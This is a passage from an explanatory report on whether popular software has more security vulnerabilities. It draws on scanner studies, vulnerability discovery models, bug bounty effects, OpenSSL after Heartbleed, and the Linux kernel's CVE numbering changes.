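### Scans of Java and PHP programs

*Is Popularity an Indicator of Software Security?* (Siavvas, Jankovic and colleagues, 2018) covered 20 of the most popular Java libraries in the Maven repository, about two million lines of code in all. It ranked them by downloads and by security warnings per thousand lines from FindBugs, a free program that searches Java code for known kinds of mistake. The rank correlation was −0.17, which, given how the study ordered its rankings, means that more popular libraries had slightly more warnings for their size. Even if there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance nearly half the time (p = 0.45).

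Their broad definition of a security warning covered four FindBugs categories: security, malicious code, errors in coordinating parallel tasks, and performance. So a warning about slow code would have counted against a library's security.

The correlation also depends heavily on one library. Spearman's formula gives −0.11 for the rankings printed in the paper, a little weaker than the published figure. SLF4J, the second most popular library, had 14.8 warnings per thousand lines, more than twice the rate of any other library. Without it, the correlation is 0.01. With only 20 libraries, a correlation would have to be about 0.45 in either direction to be statistically significant, which is as strong as the link between installs and defect reports in Debian. The study could easily have missed a moderate link.

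Ibrahim, El-Ramly and Badr (2019), in *Beware of the Vulnerability! How Vulnerable are GitHub's Most Popular PHP Applications?*, ran one scanner on the 100 most popular PHP applications on GitHub and similarly found that popularity had almost no influence on the number of vulnerabilities. Development activity, such as commits (saved changes to the code) and branches (parallel versions of it), had a moderate positive correlation with the number of vulnerabilities. The scanner reported vulnerabilities in 27% of the applications, with a median of three in each affected application. The most common kind was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people will open.

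The number of releases had almost no influence either, although it predicted reported vulnerabilities well in Ruohonen and Ramadan's data. A likely reason is that a flaw only a scanner has noticed doesn't lead to a release that fixes it. But the samples are very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Size and borrowed code

The best evidence on code size comes from Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis (2021), in *Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways*. They started with the 3,500 most-starred Java projects on GitHub that were built with Maven, and kept 1,244 that they could build and scan. They scanned each project's own code and its dependencies, the outside libraries it uses, with SpotBugs and an add-on for security flaws.

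Size was by far the best predictor of warnings. In a regression with four variables, an increase of one standard deviation in lines of code went with an increase of 0.79 standard deviations in warnings, compared with 0.12 for the number of dependencies. When Gkortzis and colleagues did not hold size fixed, the figure for dependencies was 0.77. Dependencies therefore seem to add warnings mainly because they add code, and about 78% of the code in these projects came from them.

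Size doesn't always predict warnings this well. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021), in *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, scanned nearly every package in the main Python repository and found at least one issue in a little under half. They reported that basic measures of size predicted the number of issues poorly because most packages were small. The Java projects ranged from about 1,200 to 3.6 million lines, so size could explain much more of the difference in their warnings.

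Dividing the totals gives a somewhat lower warning rate for borrowed code, about 2.5 per thousand lines compared with 3.1 for the projects' own code. Since several projects can share a library, this might mean that widely shared code is cleaner. But Gkortzis and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a project's share of borrowed code and its overall warning density.

They also tested popularity directly on the 11,328 libraries that these projects used, measuring a library's popularity by how many of the projects used it. The coefficient between popularity and warnings was −0.03, and between popularity and disclosed vulnerabilities (those already in public databases) it was −0.04. Neither was statistically significant. This test is weaker than the number of libraries suggests, because more than half of them appeared in only one project, and a library with millions of users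 elsewhere could count as unpopular.

### Why the Java and PHP studies disagree

The Java study and Ruohonen and Ramadan's PHP replication conflict less than they seem to, partly because they asked opposite questions. In the Java study, Siavvas and colleagues asked whether people could trust popular software to be safer, and found no evidence that they could. Ruohonen and Ramadan asked whether popular packages had more reported vulnerabilities, and found that they did. Both results could be true of the same software.

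They also measured different things, in different languages. Other studies help to show which difference mattered.

| Language | Link between popularity and public records | Link between popularity and scanner warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Positive (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif); none (Gkortzis and colleagues) | None (Siavvas and colleagues; Gkortzis and colleagues) |
| PHP | Positive (Ruohonen and Ramadan) | Almost none (Ibrahim and colleagues) |

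The conflicting results line up much better with how each study measured vulnerabilities than with which programming language it covered. For both Java and PHP, one study found a positive link in public records and another found little or no link in scanner warnings. The only exception to this pattern is the result for disclosed vulnerabilities in the Gkortzis study, possibly because its measure of popularity was weak.

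However, unlike the studies of records, the scans of Java and PHP programs couldn't compare popular programs with obscure ones, because Siavvas and colleagues scanned only the top 20 libraries and Ibrahim and colleagues only the top 100 applications. A study of only Debian's 20 most installed packages would likewise have missed the tenfold gap in defect reports between its most and least installed fifths. The server census did include obscure programs and still found no correlation, which suggests that the narrow samples aren't the whole explanation. But few of its servers were popular in the way a leading Java library is.

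The studies therefore most likely conflict because they measured different things, though they don't prove this. Running one scanner on all 381,993 PHP packages and comparing its warnings with the reported vulnerabilities would settle the question. If popularity predicted the reports but not the warnings, the difference would have to come either from the extra attention popular packages get or from flaws the scanner can't detect.

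### Flaws that scanners miss

Scanners detect only some kinds of flaw, which is an important objection to all these results. Most of the tools here use static analysis, which examines code without running it. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran the CodeQL scanner on thousands of files from GitHub, and they noted that it can't find mistakes in a program's logic or weaknesses that appear only when the program runs. Another common technique, fuzzing, feeds a running program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. According to *A Static Analysis of Popular C Packages in Linux* (2024), the problems detected by the static analyser in GCC, a widely used compiler, are mostly quite different from those that fuzzing finds.

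Some scanners miss entire categories of threats. In a preliminary comparison described in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), general-purpose scanners caught almost none of the threats hidden in the written instructions of agent skills. Tools that look for the same thing also disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that on the ClawHub marketplace, the OpenClaw scanner flagged 41.9% of skills as suspicious and Cisco's flagged 16.7%. Pandey and colleagues found that reading a skill's files and running it gave different results in most cases.

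A scanner that misses 70% of the flaws in every program still ranks the programs correctly, but the ranking can be wrong if popular and obscure programs have different mixtures of flaws. Suppose a popular program has 10 simple flaws that a scanner can recognize and 90 subtle ones that it can't, while an obscure program of the same size has 40 of each. The scanner would report four times as many flaws in the obscure program, although the popular one has 100 in total and the obscure one has 80.

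This worry is realistic because popular projects are presumably more likely to run scanners themselves and fix what they report. Their remaining flaws would be mostly the kind that scanners miss. Mature programs with complicated features may also have more room for logic errors than small ones. Either effect would make a scanner miss a larger share of the flaws in popular software.

This objection applies especially to the server census because 1,373 of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding appeared to be open to the network without a login. The census's finding that stars are almost unrelated to safety is therefore mostly about whether developers chose safe network settings.

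Scanner warnings still give some indication of real vulnerabilities. Gkortzis and colleagues found a medium correlation between a library's warnings and its disclosed vulnerabilities. They also checked 13 warnings in three projects by hand and judged six real, three false and four uncertain.

The scans therefore give fairly good evidence that popular programs don't have many more simple flaws than obscure programs of similar size. They give almost no evidence about subtle flaws, which people can usually find only by working out what a program is supposed to do and where it could go wrong. That takes much more effort than running a scanner, and people don't spread the effort evenly across programs.

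## How does attention turn hidden flaws into recorded ones?

The harder people search a program, the more of its flaws they find, but each extra hour tends to find fewer than the one before. In 2005, Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, computer scientists at Colorado State University, expressed this as a formula:

**y = B(1 − e^(−λE))**

Here y is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, and B is the number of latent vulnerabilities the program had to begin with, which is the most anyone could find. E is the effort people have put into the program since its release. λ (lambda) is the yield of that effort, roughly the fraction of the remaining flaws that one unit of effort uncovers, and e is the constant 2.718 (approximately).

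Nobody records how many hours people spend looking for flaws, so the two researchers estimated that effort from the number of users. In the lecture slides *Security Vulnerabilities*, Malaiya multiplies the number of people online each month by the share who use the program, then adds up the months. If 400 million people are online and a quarter of them use the program, that month adds 100 million "user-months". The reasoning is that everyday use is a kind of intensive testing, and that malicious activity grows with overall activity.

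The curve follows from the assumption that people find bugs at a rate proportional to the number remaining. Malaiya (2020) sets this out for software bugs in general in *Quantitative Security*. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds 1% of those remaining. The first unit finds one flaw, but when 50 are left, a unit finds half a flaw on average. If a program starts with B flaws and N remain after effort E, then dN/dE = −λN, where λ is a constant. The solution is N = Be^(−λE), so the number found is B(1 − e^(−λE)).

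The number of recorded flaws equals the number of latent flaws × the share found × the share recorded. In the model, the share found is 1 − e^(−λE), and the table shows how it changes with effort, E.

| λE | Share of flaws found | Effect of doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.99 times as many found |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.90 times |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.61 times |
| 1 | 63% | 1.37 times |
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 times |
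| 5 | 99% | 1.01 times |

At low effort the curve is almost a straight line, y ≈ BλE, so doubling the effort doubles the number of known flaws. Doubling the total number of flaws would do the same, but programs differ much more in number of users than in number of flaws. One program can have a million times as many users as another, so at low effort a ranking by known flaws is mostly a ranking by effort. At high effort, e^(−λE) is close to zero and y ≈ B. More searching then makes almost no difference, and programs rank by how many flaws they started with.

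In the earlier example, people had found 40% of program A's flaws and 2% of program B's. Solving the formula gives λE = 0.51 for A and 0.02 for B. If effort has the same yield in both, A has received about 25 times as much.

### Fitting the model to real products

Malaiya's slides give the results for two Microsoft operating systems. The third row of the table follows from the fitted values, and the last row comes from a later count in the same slides.

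| | Windows 98 | Windows NT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted total of flaws, B | 37 | 108 |
| Fitted yield, λ, per million user-months | 0.000505 | 0.003061 |
| Use needed to find half of B | 1,373 million user-months | 226 million user-months |
| Vulnerabilities known later | 84 | 162 |

Both curves easily passed a standard test of fit. Malaiya reports that the model fits every operating system he and Alhazmi examined. The model also fits more than a decade of records for the web servers Apache and Microsoft's IIS.

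These close fits are weaker evidence than they seem. The curves describe running totals, so many smooth, rising curves would come close. The model's estimates of the final totals also turned out to be too low. Windows 98 eventually had more than twice as many known vulnerabilities as the model estimated it would ever have.

Malaiya suggests that when programs share code, attention to one can add to the recorded flaws of another that few people still use. Windows XP inherited code from earlier versions, so researchers who found a flaw in XP sometimes found one in Windows 98 too.

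*Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, by Alhazmi and Malaiya, describes a second model, which uses calendar time instead of effort and so needs no figures on users. In this "logistic" model, dy/dt = Ay(B − y), where y is the number of flaws found so far, t is time, and A is a constant fitted to the data. The factor y represents the attention a system gains as more people adopt it, and the factor B − y shrinks as the flaws run out. The curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, is steepest when half the flaws are known, and flattens as users move to a newer version. For Windows 98, the fitted discovery rate peaks at about 1.7 vulnerabilities a month.

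The logistic model estimated that Windows NT 4.0 had 136 flaws in total, while the effort model estimated 108. Both models fitted the data well, so a good fit doesn't establish how many flaws a program has.

Early vulnerability counts can be misleading, as they were for Windows XP. In their 2005 comparison, Alhazmi and Malaiya listed 88 known vulnerabilities for XP, then about four years old, and 50 for Windows 95. XP had the lower vulnerability density because it had about 40 million lines of code, compared with about 15 million for Windows 95. They warned that XP probably had many undiscovered flaws. Malaiya's later table lists 728 vulnerabilities for XP and 46 for Windows 95, which gives XP about six times the density. Some of the added records may concern code that Microsoft introduced in updates, but most of the change probably came from years of searching.

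Both models also treat B as fixed, although developers keep adding code and, with it, new flaws. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) tested such models on web browsers. The simplest alternative in it is a straight line, with the same number of discoveries every month. Malaiya explains that this would be realistic if developers added flaws about as fast as others found and removed them and market share stayed steady, because neither the supply of flaws nor the number of people looking for them would change. Four Windows releases fit this description fairly well, with about 500 vulnerabilities between July 1998 and July 2009, or 45 a year, although Malaiya says the pattern needs more study.

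### Using software and searching it

The weakest part of the effort model is its measure of effort. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues object that people who browse the web generally don't stumble on vulnerabilities in their browser. Ordinary bugs, however, get in the way of whoever meets them, so the link between installs and defect reports in Debian may not hold for vulnerabilities. In Malaiya's figures for five versions of Windows, known vulnerabilities make up only 0.7% to 1.6% of known defects. Wide use probably leads to vulnerability reports mainly by making a program more worthwhile to search.

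The Windows fits support this objection. The yield of effort, λ, was six times higher for Windows NT 4.0 than for Windows 98, so each user-month of NT uncovered a much larger share of its remaining flaws. NT users were surely not six times better at noticing flaws. Businesses ran NT on their servers, and Malaiya lists rewards for finders and whether a system is a server or a personal computer among the factors that drive discovery. Because E counts only user-months, the extra searching that each NT user attracted raised λ instead.

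The WordPress results also show that use and search effort are different. If effort rose in proportion to installs and nobody had come close to finding all the flaws, the most installed plugins should have had about a thousand times as many recorded vulnerabilities as the least installed. They had only 2.3 times as many. Part of the gap arises because the comparison left out plugins with no recorded vulnerabilities. The rest suggests that search effort grows far more slowly than use, or that the popular plugins had few flaws left to find. Some newer models don't rely on use alone to measure effort. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* describes a class of models with separate inputs for reporters, code reuse and market share.

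Searchers also need time to learn how a system works. According to *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), the length of the "honeymoon" between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system. Code carried over from older products contributed heavily to both the rate of discovery and the number of flaws found, presumably because some people already knew it well. A new program can therefore have no recorded vulnerabilities because nobody understands it yet.

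The number of vulnerabilities disclosed also varies by month. Malaiya's figures for 1995 to 2007 show that December accounted for 20% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows NT, 21% of those in IIS and 21% of those in Internet Explorer, while an even spread would give about 8%. Programmers don't make more than twice as many mistakes in December, and the mistakes they make then may go unnoticed for years, so the peak must come from how people search for, report or date vulnerabilities.

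### Given enough eyeballs

Open-source developers often argue that public code is safer because so many people can read it. Eric Raymond, who wrote about how volunteers built Linux, put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. In the effort model, the law is a claim about the right-hand end of the curve, where enough effort finds nearly every flaw. If many people are looking, records should accumulate until no flaws are left to find, so the law doesn't imply that popular programs have few recorded vulnerabilities.

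Alexopoulos and colleagues tested how well the law describes the people who report vulnerabilities. They traced 4,756 CVE records to 2,193 people and organizations across four open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the PHP interpreter, and Mozilla's software, which includes Firefox. Years with more vulnerabilities also had more reporters, while the average number of reports per reporter stayed between one and four with no clear trend. Growth in the records therefore came from more people reporting. For Linux and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters had never reported a vulnerability to the project before. This doesn't prove that a bigger crowd causes more discoveries, because every additional discovery needs a reporter, which creates part of the correlation.

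Reporting is also very uneven, with about 20% of reporters supplying about 80% of the reports. Mozilla had the most uneven split, with 22% of reporters contributing 78% of reports, and Apache had the least, with 41% contributing 59%. Only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters had found vulnerabilities in two or more of the projects.

The most productive reporters also tended to specialize in certain kinds of flaw. Of the 18 who had reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 13 had a clear specialism, and for ten of them it was the kernel's security measures, such as permissions and encryption. At Mozilla the most common specialism was memory errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues suspect that the memory specialists often use fuzzing. Fuzzing wouldn't reveal most permission mistakes, because they don't cause crashes. One person who knows what a faulty permission check looks like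 may therefore be more useful for finding them than many extra readers.

Andrew Meneely, one of the researchers on that study, had earlier studied Linux kernel developers with a colleague named Williams. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, the two found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. They also found that vulnerable files were more common where separate groups had worked on the same code than where the developers had collaborated.

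This doesn't necessarily contradict Linus's law, because contributing to code isn't the same as reviewing it. Someone who changes a file usually wants to add a feature or fix a particular problem, and may read only the lines relevant to that. Each change can also introduce a mistake, especially if the person making it doesn't know what the other developers assumed. In the effort model, contributors raise B by writing code, and raise E only if they also look for flaws. Only 35% of the people who reported vulnerabilities in the four projects had ever added code to the project.

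The factor of 16 has other possible causes. Large, central files attract many developers, but they would have more flaws even if one person had written them, and flaw hunters are also most likely to read them. Meneely and Williams counted known vulnerabilities, so their result may partly reflect where people had looked. It still rules out one simple reading of the law, that a file must be safe because many developers have worked on it.

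### Which features go with more recorded vulnerabilities?

Zhang, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Empirical Study of Important Features Indicative of Discovered Vulnerabilities*, studied which features of a program go with more CVE records. They compared 780 open-source applications on GitHub, which had 6,498 CVE records in total from January 2008 to October 2017. For each application, they collected 34 features covering its popularity, developers, code and warnings from a simple scanner. The table shows how strongly some of these features correlated with the number of CVE records.

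| Feature | Correlation with CVE records |
|---|---|
| Commits | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.34 |
| Functions (named blocks of code) | 0.27 |
| Files | 0.26 |
| Lines of code | 0.20 |
| Forks | 0.14 |
| Watchers | 0.14 |
| Contributors | 0.13 |
| Stars | 0.08 |

Activity and age mattered more than size, and popularity mattered least. Zhang and colleagues concluded that both complexity and human factors help explain how many flaws people discover. They compare two web publishing systems, SiberianCMS, with 1.86 million lines of code, and opencms-core, with 0.78 million. The smaller system, opencms-core, had more recorded vulnerabilities. It had been public for 2,331 days, compared with 601 for SiberianCMS, so people had almost four times as long to find its flaws.

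In the Maven study, projects with CVE records usually had more stars than those without. Zhang and colleagues may have found a weak result for stars because they included only applications with at least one record. Stars may help predict whether anyone has examined a project at all, but be of little help in predicting how many flaws they then found. Among WordPress plugins that already had a record, installs were a better predictor of that number, perhaps because they measure use directly.

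Zhang and colleagues also trained several kinds of prediction model on the features. The best one used only watchers, contributors, commits and age, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.875 with the real numbers of CVE records. When they removed all the popularity features and retrained the model on the rest, the correlation was still 0.86.

This result supports only cautious conclusions. None of the four features directly measures the code, but the number of commits had a correlation of 0.63 with lines of code, so it could have given the model indirect information about size. The number of contributors had a correlation of 0.67 with watchers, so removing the popularity features didn't remove all the information about popularity. The predictions were off by 6.4 records on average, when the average application had only 8.3, and a few applications with very many records probably account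 for much of the high correlation.

Size mattered more when Zhang and colleagues sorted the applications into groups. Applications smaller than about 0.7 megabytes had 1.4 records on average, those up to about 37 megabytes had 7, and larger ones had 24. Some large applications still had very few. The pattern in Debian is similar, but with number of users instead of size. A program probably needs both a lot of code and a lot of attention to accumulate a long list of recorded vulnerabilities.

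Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, had 140 records, but the model's best prediction was 7. Of the 140, 132 came out in two batches in 2017, and one group was behind 90 of them. The other eight records nearly match the prediction. Features that change slowly, such as age and commits, can't predict when somebody will decide to examine a program thoroughly.

### Signs of security investment

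A project can also direct attention to its own security. Walden, Doyle and colleagues, in *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, followed 14 popular PHP applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, from the summer of 2006 to the summer of 2008. They ran the same commercial scanner on one version of each application a week, which makes this another uniform check. They also scored each project from 0 to 4, with one point for each of these on its website: advice on installing the program securely, an email address for security reports, a list of known vulnerabilities, and guidance for developers on writing secure code.

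Projects with higher scores tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the score and the change in vulnerability density. Measures of code complexity had correlations of at most 0.31 with vulnerability density. The contrast is suggestive, but the first figure concerns the change in density and the second its level.

Across the whole collection, density fell from 8.88 vulnerabilities per thousand lines to 3.30, and the number the scanner found fell from 7,750 to 4,628 while the code grew by 61%. But density rose in eight of the 14 projects. Photo Organizer's density, the highest of all, fell by about half, from 121.4 to 60.9.

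A security page doesn't fix code, so the score must reflect something else, such as developers who care about security and have time for it. The score could also result from past flaws, since a project with many known flaws has a reason to set up a security address and more room to improve. The study's 14 projects are too few to separate these explanations.

SquirrelMail, an email program, was the only project to score 4. Early in the study, its developers replaced all of its input handling in one large change, and the number of flaws the scanner found dropped sharply. After one more fix, the number stayed constant even though the program kept growing. A redesign like this can remove flaws that nobody had found individually, so it reduces the number of hidden flaws without necessarily adding to the recorded ones.

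Walden and colleagues also compared the scanner's results with the National Vulnerability Database. An application's number of recorded vulnerabilities had a rank correlation of 0.53 with its popularity on Freshmeat, a website that listed open-source software, but no correlation with the vulnerability density that the scanner measured. Both measures cover the same 14 applications, whereas the earlier PHP evidence came from separate studies of different programs. The comparison is still imperfect because the database count is a total and the scanner's density is adjusted for size.

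The scanner found roughly ten times as many vulnerabilities as the database listed. Of 298 findings checked by hand, 54 (18%) were false alarms, which leaves about eight real findings for each recorded one. Part of the difference is because one CVE record can cover several similar flaws, and some of the findings may have been hard to exploit. Even so, most of what this one tool detected in these well-known programs had no public record.

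### Money and installs

Payment is one of the most direct ways to steer effort. Some bounty programmes for WordPress plugins pay more for the same flaw when the plugin has more installs. As an invented example, a flaw might pay $2,000 in a plugin with a million installs and $50 in one with a thousand. A hunter who wants to earn $50 an hour could then spend up to 40 hours on each flaw in the popular plugin but only one hour on each in the obscure one. The hunter would find the easy flaws and many of the difficult ones in the popular plugin, while any flaw in the obscure plugin that takes more than an hour to find would stay hidden.

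Paying researchers more for flaws in plugins with more installs would produce a link between installs and recorded vulnerabilities even if every plugin had the same number of flaws. Eligibility rules can have the same effect, including those of programmes that offer AI scanning to selected projects. Payment by installs makes sense for the sponsor, because a flaw in a plugin with a million installs can harm more people, but the resulting counts can't show which plugins have more flaws.

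The link between a plugin's popularity and its recorded flaws should weaken as the plugin gets safer. Once hunters have found the easy flaws in a popular plugin, the next one might take 80 hours to find, so a $2,000 bounty works out to only $25 an hour. Hunters then earn more by examining a less popular plugin that nobody has searched, even if the bounty per flaw is lower.

Bounties explain only a small part of the records for large open-source projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that reports connected with bounties were a minority in all four projects. On HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes, they found public information on payments for 142 of PHP's 638 CVE records (22%), 15 of Apache's 249 (6%) and 4 of 2,566 (0.2%) for the Linux kernel, which had by far the most records. These figures are minimums because not all bounties are public.

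Employers probably direct more of the searching than bounties do. About half of all the reports came from people who named their organization, which usually wasn't the one behind the project. A company that depends on Linux has a reason to pay staff to examine it, and widely used software has more such companies. Reputation may also matter, since finding a flaw in Firefox looks better on a résumé than finding one in a little-known program.

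### Attackers search too

The effort model adds up the effort of everyone who looks for flaws, including attackers. This may be reasonable for predicting discoveries, but normally only defenders report what they find. As Alexopoulos and colleagues note, knowledge of a vulnerability can be worth money on the black market, which gives attackers a motive to keep it secret. In the identity, an attacker's discovery raises the share found and lowers the share recorded. The flaw enters the public count only if someone later notices the attack or finds the same flaw independently.

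Walden and colleagues suggested that popular applications might have more recorded vulnerabilities because attackers put more effort into widely deployed systems or because researchers prefer well-known ones. Either would raise the count, but it is much better for users if the increase comes from researchers reporting flaws. Malaiya similarly argues that risk comes from flaws that somebody has discovered and nobody has patched, rather than from those developers have already found and fixed.

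Attackers can also stop searching sooner than defenders, because they may need only one reliable way in, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Attackers can often skip the search by using flaws that defenders have published, as the makers of Flashback did.

Defenders' attention still protects users, because it often uncovers flaws that only attackers would otherwise know about. Suppose attackers find 10% of the flaws in program A and program B, searching independently of defenders. They find five of A's 50 flaws, and about three of those are unknown to defenders, who already know about 40% of A's flaws. They find 20 of B's 200 flaws, and almost all of those are unknown to defenders, who know about only 2% of B's flaws. Real searches overlap more than this, because flaws that are easy for one group to find are usually easy for the other. Attackers also have less reason to search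 an obscure program, unless one of its few users is valuable enough to justify the work.

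## What happens to the count when attention or the recording rules change suddenly?

Programs with many users usually get a lot of attention too, so comparing programs can't fully separate the effects of use and attention. Separating them is easier when attention or the recording rules change suddenly while the number of users stays about the same, as happened with OpenSSL in 2014 and the Linux kernel in 2024. In 2026, a change at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) affected what researchers can count for almost every program at once.

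### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers, including those between browsers and websites. On 7 April 2014, its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private keys and passwords remotely. It exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites.

Before Heartbleed, the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unaddressed issues (Walden, 2020, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*). Its developers had once fixed bugs that an automated scanner reported, but their commit messages did not mention the scanner between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after Heartbleed.

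Walden counted the CVE records on the project's own list of vulnerabilities.

| Period | CVE records | Records a year | Average severity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2013 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The average for the first period is low partly because the project reported no vulnerabilities before 2002. In the four years before Heartbleed, the average was 7 a year. The annual number then rose to a little more than four times that, stayed high for three years and fell back to its earlier level.

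Growth in use can't explain the rise. OpenSSL was still the most common library of its kind on public web servers five years after Heartbleed, but it may have lost some users because Google and the OpenBSD project each started their own version of the code in 2014.

Only five of the 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the increase did not come from developers suddenly writing worse code. The other 86 flaws already existed when people started looking harder. In the identity recorded = latent × share found × share recorded, mainly the share found changed. With 64 flaws already known and at least 86 still undiscovered, people had found at most 43% of the flaws in OpenSSL, one of the internet's most important libraries.

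The other two terms probably changed as well. OpenSSL had no policy for handling vulnerabilities until late 2014, so its developers may have fixed some earlier flaws without requesting a CVE number. If so, the share recorded also rose. In the two years after Heartbleed, the developers deleted 315 source files, many of them for obsolete systems and insecure old protocols. The latent total fell because any flaws in those files disappeared without being recorded.

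Walden's data can't show which kind of attention mattered most, because so much changed at once. The Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The team grew from two main developers to 15 members by December 2014, and commits rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The developers also began reviewing every submission and reformatted the whole code base to make it easier to read. The paid audit directly accounts for little of the rise in reported vulnerabilities, since only one report names the audit team. Fuzzing found the flaw in all 16 reports that name a technique, but the other reports don't name one.

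It is also unclear why the number of records fell after 2016. Searchers may have run out of easy-to-find flaws, or outsiders may have lost interest. The drop in average severity fits the first explanation somewhat better.

Comparing programs at a single date would have given a misleading picture of OpenSSL both before and after the rise. At the end of 2013, it was an extremely popular library with few recorded vulnerabilities, which would have suggested that popular software is safe. Three years later it had 155 records in a smaller code base. Its vulnerability density had more than doubled while its code was improving, so the same comparison would have suggested that popular software is full of flaws. Walden concluded that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security.

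### The Linux kernel becomes its own numbering authority

Linux kernel developers long wanted little to do with CVE numbers, because they regard a security flaw as a bug like any other. According to heise's article *Linux*, they sometimes removed the numbers from descriptions of fixes to hide that a fix concerned security. Outsiders also obtained numbers for flaws that the developers thought doubtful. *CVEs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives such "ongoing abuses" as a reason for the developers taking control of the numbering. The kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 13 February 2024.

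It then issued about ten times as many numbers for the kernel as other bodies had before (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*). The kernel had 5,803 records in 2025, so the earlier rate was presumably several hundred a year.

The documentation describes the team as "overly cautious" and says that it assigns CVE numbers to "any bugfix that they identify". In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024), one of the team's three members, objected that people take the second phrase too literally. The members review every change to the stable versions of the kernel and vote on whether it fixes a possible security problem. Over the first few months they assigned numbers to 863 of 16,514 changes, about 5%. Like Kroah-Hartman, Jones argued that the team can't pick out only the serious flaws, since a flaw that is harmless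 on one machine may be easy to exploit on another.

Even so, the criteria are broad. When the kernel detects certain internal problems, it prints a warning and carries on, but some owners set their systems to halt at any warning. The team therefore assigns a CVE number to every fix for a warning that a user can trigger. Without this rule the total would drop greatly, according to the team's post *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026). The post also shows that a change needed three votes to get a number without further discussion in 2024, but only two by 2026. TuxCare, which sells security updates for Linux and so has to deal with every number, objects in *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024) that most of the early numbers went to trivial bug fixes, with more than 1,100 numbers issued in May 2024 alone.

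Many of the new CVE numbers were for old fixes. *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Coopersmith, 2024) includes figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said the team was still filling in earlier years from another database. The table compares those figures with the ones he posted when the team reached its 10,000th CVE number, around the end of 2025.

| Year developers fixed the bug | Numbers assigned by May 2024 | Numbers assigned by about the end of 2025 |
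|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 304 | 732 |
| 2022 | 43 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 180 | 1,464 |

The bugs fixed in 2022 did not change between the two counts, but the team had gone back and numbered them. The later figures include only 2,421 numbers for bugs fixed in 2025, so more than half of the 5,803 records published that year must have been for bugs fixed earlier. A chart of records by publication date would make 2025 look like a terrible year for the kernel, mostly because the team was numbering older fixes.

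An independent measure confirms that discovery had not sped up. When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a tag naming the earlier change that caused it, whether or not the bug gets a CVE number. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) uses these tags to calculate how often code of a given age needed fixing each year, and compares that with the long-run rate for code of the same age. In every year from 2018 to 2025, the rate was between 0.8 and 1.15 times the norm. Because the tags cover bugs of all kinds, a small change in security flaws could go unnoticed, but not a tenfold one. The jump in records after February 2024 therefore came almost entirely from recording a larger share of the flaws found.

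In 2026, with AI tools in wide use, the share found also changed, and Beale's figures can be used to roughly separate the two changes. The table covers fixes to kernel code more than six months old.

| | Average quarter, October 2024 to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 2,281 | 8,183 | 3.6 times |
| Share of fixes with a CVE number | 22% | 38% | 1.7 times |
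| Fixes with a CVE number | about 500 | about 3,100 | about 6.2 times |

CVE records rose sixfold while the number of fixes rose 3.6 times, so the records alone overstate how much discovery sped up. Even the 3.6 is slightly too high, because developers were also tagging their fixes more consistently, which accounts for a factor of about 1.12 to 1.15. The second row is harder to interpret. The team may have started assigning CVE numbers more readily, but a larger share of the bugs may also have deserved one, since fixes that mention a use-after-free, a dangerous kind of memory error, rose from 78 a quarter to 607.

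The rule change would also have distorted studies that compared the kernel with other programs. The kernel's record count grew about tenfold for reasons unrelated to its users or its code, and one extreme count can push up an ordinary correlation, as the earlier example of five invented programs showed. Such a study could therefore have found a much stronger link between popularity and vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2023.

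The larger count doesn't measure danger to users either. The team normally assigns a number one or two weeks after the fix is released, so most of these records describe flaws that an up-to-date system no longer has. In early 2026 the team was issuing about 60 numbers a week, of which about 10 applied to an average Linux system.

WordPress went through a similar change three years before the kernel. Patchstack and Wordfence, another plugin security specialist, became CNAs in June 2021. The yearly total for all software rose from 26,235 in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021, and according to jericho.blog (2026), Patchstack's output was a noticeable part of the increase. In Ruohonen's 2018 data, only about 28% of the listed plugin vulnerabilities had an NVD entry, so the new CNAs had many known flaws to number. A plugin study based on CVE records would give very different answers before and after 2021.

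### The National Vulnerability Database stops enriching everything

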